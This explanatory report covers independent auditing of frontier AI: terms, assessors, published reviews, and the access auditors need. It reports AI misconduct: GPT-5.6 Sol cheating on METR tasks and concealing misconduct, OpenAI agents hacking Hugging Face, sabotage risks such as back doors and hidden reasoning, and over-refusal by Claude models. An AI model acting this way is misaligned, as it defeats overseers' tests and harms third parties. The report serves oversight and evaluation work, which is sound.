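# Independent AI auditing: who audits, who accredits the auditors, and why international capacity lags

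## What counts as an independent AI audit

An independent AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by outsiders who see evidence the public cannot and report a conclusion others can rely on. The practice borrows from financial auditing and product testing, in which accountants check a company's books and laboratories test electrical goods so that investors and shoppers don't have to. An AI auditor might check whether a chatbot's safeguards work as its maker claims, or how well the maker protects the underlying model from theft.

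AI auditing is a young field. "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point," said Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Demand for audits has since grown faster than the rules for them. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. It is also still unsettled what the auditors should do. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

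### Six terms and a toaster

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "audit" inconsistently. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington civil-liberties group, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably. Researchers also define "audit" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) applies it to structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it only for tests of the technology and prefers "assurance" for assessments that cover both technology and process, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

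Two sources distinguish the terms more carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from several dozen researchers, separates evaluation, verification, assessment and audit. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), from the two organisations that publish most worldwide technical standards, provides an international vocabulary for certification and accreditation. The example of a toaster shows how the six terms differ.

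| Term | Meaning | For a toaster | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or characterising what something does | An engineer measures how hot the casing gets | A tester counts the hacking tasks a model can complete |
| Verification | Confirming that a specific claim is true | An engineer checks that the toaster draws the 900 watts printed on the box | A tester checks the developer's figure for the computing power used in training |
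| Assessment | Any activity that evaluates, verifies or does both | The heat test, the wattage check, or both | The hacking test, the computing check, or both |
| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party, made against stated claims or criteria and ending in a reported conclusion | An inspector compares the design, test records and production line with a safety standard and reports the result | Outside experts compare the developer's models, records and staff accounts with its published safety policy and report the result |
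| Certification | A third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements | A laboratory grants the toaster its safety mark | A certifier issues a certificate for the developer's risk-management system |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body's formal recognition that an auditor, certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined task | A national body approves the laboratory to test kitchen appliances | A national body approves the certifier to judge AI management systems |

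The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "conformity assessment" as the umbrella term for showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. It covers everything from bench tests to accreditation.

Safety marks stand for very different amounts of checking. The UL mark, which Brundage and colleagues say appears on 22 billion products a year, means that Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, has certified the product. The European CE mark often rests on the manufacturer's declaration. The manufacturer must test against agreed standards, keep the technical documents and accept legal responsibility, but the design must be reviewed by a "notified body", an assessor designated by an EU member state, only if the product is high-risk. According to Standards Portal's *conformity assessment approaches*, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own goods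 and declare that they conform, but it may not certify them. Under this rule, an AI company that announces its new model has passed the company's own safety tests has made a declaration rather than certified the model.

ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming that claims about past events are true, and validation as confirming only that claims about an intended future use are plausible. An auditor can verify the claim "The model refused 99% of dangerous requests in our tests", but can't confirm "The model is safe to release" in the same way, because that claim is mostly about the future. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, for any specific claim or commitment, so readers of an AI audit have to look at the claim itself to know how much the auditor could have established.

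### Who does the checking, and what they check

Conformity assessments are also classified by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a department store does when it tests toasters before ordering them. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses much the same division between supplier, purchaser and independent body.

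Under these definitions, an audit's type depends on who controls it, not who pays for it. If a company hires a consultant to run an internal audit under the company's direction, ISO/IEC still counts the work as first-party. When a manufacturer pays a laboratory to certify its goods, the work is third-party as long as the laboratory decides the result. Six promises to hire an external auditor could therefore lead to first-party or third-party work, depending on the contracts.

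Some AI researchers define third-party audits more strictly. The AI Now Institute describes them as the work of journalists, independent researchers or others with no contractual relationship to the audit target, which would exclude every laboratory that a manufacturer pays. The ISO/IEC definition is more practical for an audit that needs company secrets, because access to secrets nearly always comes with a contract. But a paid auditor can be free of the company's control and still hope for its repeat business. ISO/IEC therefore distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and asks who controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are published. Knowing this is probably more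 useful to a reader than knowing that an audit is labelled "third-party".

AI audits differ in what they examine as well as in who conducts them. Some examine a model, which is the trained network itself. Others examine a deployed system, which is the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring that turn it into a product. An audit of a management process looks at how the company identifies risks and decides on releases. An audit of the whole company covers all of this, along with the computing hardware and the people in charge.

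A correct finding about a model, the product built on it or the company running it can mislead about the others. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once someone builds it into software that strings together many tool calls. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low. A company may also run a well-defended public product while leaving the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on poorly protected servers. An audit of the public product would miss the danger that a thief could take the weights and get the model without its filters.

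### The chain of reliance

An AI audit needs five things: a written standard, an auditee (the company or system under audit), an auditor, an accreditation body that supervises the auditor, and someone who relies on the result, such as a hospital buying the model, an insurer pricing the risk or a regulator enforcing a law. Product safety testing works the same way. Someone buying a toaster can trust the safety mark without reading the test report because a laboratory has tested the product against a standard that defines "safe", and an accreditation body has checked that the laboratory is competent.

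Without a standard, an auditor can only check the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could verify that claim without making anyone safer. Without shared criteria, two auditors can also examine the same model and disagree about whether it passed.

An auditee that keeps its records closed leaves outsiders to test whatever is on sale.

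Without an outside auditor, a company assesses its own work, and the best-known warning about this comes from aviation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Among the Boeing employees assigned to represent the regulator's interests, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. These figures show that checkers can feel pressured when their employer has a delivery schedule to meet, though they do not prove that an outside certifier would have caught the fault.

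Without an accreditation body or other supervisor, people who rely on an audit cannot tell whether the auditor was careful or lenient, and a company can shop around for a lenient one. The United States had this problem with financial audits. After the energy firm Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

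The relying party, which acts on the audit's results, is the easiest part of the system to overlook. The CE system works in part because retailers ask for the paperwork, insurers use it to price cover, and authorities can order recalls. If no one acts on AI audits, paying for one puts a careful developer at a financial disadvantage to a careless one.

### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies developers' claims about safety and security and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By frontier AI they mean general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests, which excludes specialized systems such as self-driving cars. A developer is a company that trains such models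 or significantly extends what they can do. Companies that only build products on someone else's model fall outside the definition. The proposal focuses on models whose weights the developer keeps private.

"Deep" access can include the model's internals, training records, logs of computing use, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff, with more access needed for audits meant to give more confidence. "Secure" means protecting the company's secrets, for instance by letting only part of the audit team see certain files, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Documents alone are not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

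The definition describes a goal more than a practice. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", although they counted one outside review of a company's risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. Because some of them work for organisations that already test models for developers and would do the auditing, their definition is worth testing on difficult cases.

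Government testing of AI models before release comes close to an independent audit. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined advanced models before launch, sometimes with non-public access, and developers fixed problems that the two bodies found. When such a body only measures what a model can do, it has carried out an evaluation. To carry out an audit, it would also have to compare the result with a claim or criterion and report a conclusion.

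Two developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Each is independent in the ISO/IEC sense because neither controls the other. But impartiality is a problem. Each developer gains from finding fault with a rival's models, but also has a reason to go easy because the rival is testing its models too.

A journalist who tests a chatbot through the public product doesn't report to anyone at the company, and the AI Now Institute would call the result a third-party audit. Under the stricter definition, it is an outside evaluation because the journalist doesn't see the company's internal records or unreleased systems.

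A management-system certificate comes from a real audit, in which an outsider checks internal records against a published standard. But the certificate is only one part of a frontier AI audit, because it covers procedures, and a developer can follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model.

An internal audit team may have the best access of anyone and fails the definition anyway, because it answers to the company.

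### What disclosure and audits each leave undone

Developers already publish "system cards", reports on a new model's abilities and risks, but Brundage and colleagues think, with good reason, that even fuller publication would not make auditors unnecessary. Some facts should stay secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would itself help that person. Some of the riskiest systems may run only inside the company. And a reader of a public report cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor who has read the full version can say whether the public one is accurate and whether the company had good reason for what it cut. Public reports are still useful because they give auditors claims to check.

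An audit produces evidence about whether a company follows a standard, but someone else must write the standard and punish companies that break it. Employees who report problems the auditor didn't see still need legal protection, and a hospital still needs a separate assessment of whether an audited model suits it.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines an audit as an examination against requirements that already exist, so an audit can miss hazards those requirements don't cover. A toaster can meet every clause of its standard and still have a hazard that the standards committee never thought of. With AI, the unforeseen hazards may be the important ones, so Bogen warns against pursuing narrow, specific tests at the expense of open-ended exploration, which is how people discover harms that aren't on any checklist.

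People also tend to expect too much of audits. Accountants call this the "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance, and audits have a weak record of catching deceit. A formal statement of conformity also carries no legal guarantee by itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that a favourable audit can help a company that behaved responsibly defend itself in court, but a shallow audit could give the same help to a company that behaved irresponsibly.

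## Who assesses AI systems today

Government institutes, small non-profits, security and certification firms, accountants, academics and journalists all examine AI systems from outside, but they see very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in assessments voluntarily and had a large say in the terms. None of these assessors could compel a company to show them anything.

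| Assessor | What it examines | Usual access | Who pays | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes (UK AISI, US CAISI) | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and the safeguards against them | Early versions of models, sometimes with internal documents | Taxpayers | Usually little, though UK AISI shares more than most |
| Non-profit evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | Autonomy, deception and developers' own arguments about risk | Early versions, sometimes with confidential documents | Donors and, for some, developers | Reports, often after the developer has reviewed them |
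| Security and certification firms | Networks, data handling and management procedures | Whatever the contract allows | The company under assessment | Certificates, with few public details |
| Large accounting firms | Records and procedures, against written criteria | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company under assessment | A formal opinion, not always public |
| Academics and journalists | Products on sale and published policies | The same as any customer | Universities, grants and employers | Whatever they choose |

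National institutes get some of the earliest access to new models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave the US and UK institutes early versions of o3, one of its 2025 models. The US institute tested the model's hacking and biological abilities, and the UK institute's tests included hacking and chemistry. Institutes can also use commercial evaluators. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced such an arrangement with the US institute and argued that it would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. Scale AI has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells testing.

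Many of the best-documented outside assessments come from METR, a US non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

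Other non-profits specialise. Apollo Research tests mainly for deception, Transluce studies models' internal workings and SecureBio assesses biological risks. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20.

Security firms have long tested corporate networks by trying to break into them and certified how companies protect data. Some AI developers hire them for this work. Checks for risks specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights, are far less developed. Specialists such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs use prompts to try to get past models' safeguards, but they usually test one system at a time. These tests may miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

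Accountants have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for examining things other than financial statements. As the audit firm BABL AI explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the standard gives separate roles to the party responsible for the subject being examined, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the work and the practitioner who examines it. Separating these roles helps show who answers to whom, but the standard doesn't define what makes an AI model safe.

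Academics and journalists can publish without anyone's permission, so they are the hardest assessors for a company to silence. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But academics and journalists see only what the public sees, and some security research requires breaking a product's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for people who do such research in good faith.

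### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, gives the developers' own position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It thinks outsiders can help a developer in three ways.

Outsiders can check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or following its whole argument from test results to the decision to release. A reviewer might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Outsiders can also use their own methods to test whether a safety claim is robust. They can provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance in areas that involve classified information.

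The Forum says outside assessment supplements a company's internal safety work and doesn't replace it. It leaves the developer to decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessment should go. A model far from any dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check, while one close to a threshold may also need independent tests.

This is a sensible way for a company to catch its own mistakes. It is less helpful to a hospital or an insurer that has to rely on the result, because the Forum intends it mainly for the developer. The Forum mentions outsiders' confidence as a benefit but gives outsiders no right to an assessment or its findings. Its report explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, so it isn't an argument against mandatory audits.

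### Four published assessments

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting a back door in code or poisoning its successors' training data. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning while doing them and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

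METR examined that argument over about ten weeks for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It worked mainly from documents and answers to questions rather than new tests. It read the unredacted report, an internal critique and samples of test data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

One item on the checklist concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People and software check this text for signs of bad intentions, so training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning could make it misleading. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The outside review led to a correction, but METR still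 depended on Anthropic to investigate and report back honestly.

METR had few ways to check whether Anthropic had answered honestly. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into the models.

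METR agreed that the risk was very low but still had three significant objections, down from six in an earlier draft. It thought, for instance, that Opus 4 might pursue simple bad motives without ever writing them down, and might recognise when it was being tested. METR judged that these objections didn't change the conclusion because the model's abilities were limited. It also found Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

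That reassurance weakens as models improve. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer working before release doesn't have.

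OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, which would let anyone retrain it. To find out whether a malicious user could make the model highly capable in biology or hacking, the company tried to do so itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the equipment or expertise to repeat the experiment, so the company asked external reviewers, including METR, to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. It concluded that even the retrained model stayed below its threshold for high capability, and released the weights.

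The published reasons let readers see where the reviewers disagreed with OpenAI, but the company still ran the experiment itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, which avoided errors but made them less useful. The tests didn't cover how either company protects its model weights or decides on releases.

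METR's (2026) assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol may be the most informative outside assessment of a 2026 model, even though its main measurement failed. Before OpenAI launched the model, METR tried to measure its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR had a version without safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

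METR's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model hadn't reached even the lower threshold, "High". METR doesn't endorse that stronger claim in its published summary.

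METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model concealing misconduct and had told METR about it, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. But METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection, and that a conventional test before release couldn't determine whether it had.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reported that it had changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

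### Practice at the end of 2025

The four cases are better than typical practice. Brundage and colleagues drew on published work and their own experience to survey practice as of December 2025 on seven dimensions, and found serious gaps on every one.

Public reporting was sparse. System cards sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentioned third-party assessments but usually didn't say who had done them, so readers couldn't ask the assessors what they had found.

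Most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. Early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Companies also capped the number of questions. Some updated models halfway through a test or switched to weaker versions under heavy demand without telling anyone, so an evaluator could finish an assessment without being sure which model it described.

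The same haste also made evaluations less rigorous. Evaluators often had only days, whereas aircraft certification takes months, and they had a fraction of the developers' staff and computing power. Failing to find a dangerous behaviour in that time is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, and the model may be capable of worse than anything the testers saw.

There was little standardisation in AI assessment. Companies and evaluators negotiated confidential contracts one at a time, and evaluators scored systems differently, so readers could seldom compare results. Developers also often changed their systems after an evaluation without giving outsiders a chance to repeat it, and nobody could say how long the old result stayed valid.

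Assessments were also narrow in scope. Assessors concentrated on what models could do and, increasingly, on what they tended to do, but rarely examined the companies that built the models. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

The last dimension Brundage and colleagues consider is scale and independence. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release. Evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access to the next model and sometimes for money, which gave them a reason to soften unfavorable findings.

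### New money and early standards

Some of this changed in 2026, most clearly the scope of assessments. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, METR published a report on a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They are closer to company audits than model tests are, because they examine internal monitoring, a control that outsiders normally have to take on trust.

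METR also began to review successive Anthropic risk reports, a modest step towards continuity. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That should ease the shortage of staff and computing power at one evaluator, but more funding won't get it access that a developer doesn't want to give.

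The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank launched in January 2026, aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the lead author of the survey, co-founded it. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute doesn't intend to become a major auditor. It plans to run pilot audits, build tools for auditors, develop detailed standards and persuade insurers, investors and governments to ask for audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, while METR refuses money from current employees of such companies.

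AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, which outside evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. The other founders are METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. A common standard could help evaluators negotiate with developers, since a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms would find the same terms elsewhere.

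The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It governs the relationship between evaluator and developer and doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. Brundage, whose colleagues helped to write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed successor that specifies, for example, when a company must give auditors information about training and whether they should discuss it on the company's premises.

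Developers and governments have also written their own guidance. In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. The company explains in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools the model could use, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. Readers can tell that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon might be 11 hours or 270 hours only because of such disclosure.

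In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives guidance for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute has separately argued for as much openness as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

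Better disclosure would make assessments easier to compare, but developers would still control their publication. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, assessors need the company's written approval before publishing research, and the results of testing an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information.

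## What auditors examine and how much assurance they can give

The agreement between an auditor and a developer determines much of what the audit can find. The two sides first agree on a scope and sign a contract. The auditor then gets access, gathers evidence and shows draft findings to the developer, which responds. After that, the auditor issues a final report, which the developer may partly redact, and later checks whether the developer has fixed the problems.

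An investigation in the summer of 2026 left a public record of most of these steps. In July, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate, and they published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This was an assessment rather than an audit, because the investigators set out to understand an incident and didn't measure OpenAI against a standard, but audits raise the same problems at each step.

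### From scope to follow-up

The scope of an audit states which risks and which parts of the company the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues propose covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered all of them except incidents that involved other kinds of AI or did not cause very significant harm.

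An audit can cover less than this, as long as readers know what the auditor left out. According to Redwood Research, the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another one. The investigation can therefore help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

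The contract makes the audit's scope binding by setting out what the auditor may see, how long the work lasts, who may publish what, and what happens to an auditor who leaks secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

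Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they work, which is harder with a fixed list of questions, because an important problem may only emerge during the audit. They also recommend that auditors write down their tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass marks to fit the results.

Auditors run tests, read records and interview staff, and compare what they learn from each. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding its worst files.

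The company then sees the draft and can correct factual errors or supply evidence that the auditor missed. This is fair to the company but also gives it a chance to soften the report. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's feedback had led to corrections and to edits of "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Corrections make a report more accurate, but changes of emphasis and tone are harder to judge because someone who reads only the final version can't tell whether a finding became milder. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final audit record with the auditor's answers.

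The final report should give the audit's scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

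How much the public version leaves out is disputed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were reasonably worried about trade secrets, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger.

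Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

An auditor can reduce this problem by describing the effect of the redactions. METR and Redwood stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

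In the last step, auditors check the repairs. Companies that hire hackers to test their networks often go through several rounds of attack and repair, and Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to work similarly, with some repairs made before publication. A favourable report may therefore describe a system that had much more serious problems when the audit began. Reports would be more useful if they also recorded the original problems.

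### What each kind of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* distinguishes between querying a model from outside (black-box access), seeing its inner workings (white-box) and seeing how the company trained and deployed it (outside-the-box). Brundage and colleagues add grey-box access, a partial view of the inner workings. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access, such as records and interviews, is separate, so an auditor might have thousands of company documents and still see no more of the model than a customer does.

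| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | Why the access in the row above isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's prompts | Does the model explain how to make a nerve agent when a tester asks? | No row above; public documents contain only what the company chose to publish |
| Grey-box | Some inner workings, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities behind its words | Did the model's reasoning mention a possible test before it refused? | The refusal looks the same either way |
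| White-box | The weights, the architecture and the full internal activity | Could someone who stole the weights retrain the model to stop refusing? | An auditor can't retrain a model by reading its reasoning |
| Documents | Internal test results, incident reports, minutes and training records | Did the company leave a bad test result out of its public report? | The weights hold no record of the company's tests |
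| Compute records | Logs of the jobs that ran on the company's chips | Did the company train a large model that its documents don't mention? | Documents cover only what someone wrote down |
| Staff | Interviews and informal conversations | Did the manager who approved the launch feel free to refuse? | Computer logs don't record pressure from a boss |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system. Stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which helps explain why companies resist it.

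More access helps auditors answer some questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied the size of the probe, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness. Seeing inside the model reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense, since an auditor estimating the difference between two averages of a model's outputs mostly needs more outputs.

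In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different query. A lender, for example, could give an auditor the model's decision on a different applicant from the one the auditor asked about. Probes that used only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, however many queries they made. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to about 0.69.

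The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer of the model scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any internal layers. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the models told kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on.

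The first two tasks used tiny models and the third used openly available ones, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to a frontier audit. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should choose the question first and then negotiate for the access it requires. For some questions, more queries can't replace access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

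Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks auditors need people more than documents. He told Krywko that an audit team also needs a counterpart for every job on the development side, because nobody can audit a job that no one on the team knows. For example, an auditor who has trained large models is more likely to know which awkward questions to ask the engineer who trained the model being audited.

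METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied mainly on documents and still led to a correction, so Chiodo goes too far when he says that a million documents are worth no more than none. But the error came to light only because METR could ask for details, which supports his larger point that auditors need someone to question.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, lets auditors certify that management processes exist but doesn't address whether the staff involved understand what they are doing. A voluntary standard for outside evaluators covers access to systems, data and documents, but doesn't require access to the people who built the system. Auditors stationed inside a company would meet more of those people, but this could make them less independent.

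### Secure test environments

A company that opens its systems to an auditor risks leaking its model weights or training methods. The auditor also takes a risk, because a company that sees the test questions can train its next model to answer them, which makes the test worthless.

A secure test environment lets the auditor run tests and examine the results without being able to take the model away, and it keeps the company from watching or influencing the tests. The simplest version is a locked room on the company's premises or a monitored company laptop. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that the information could distort.

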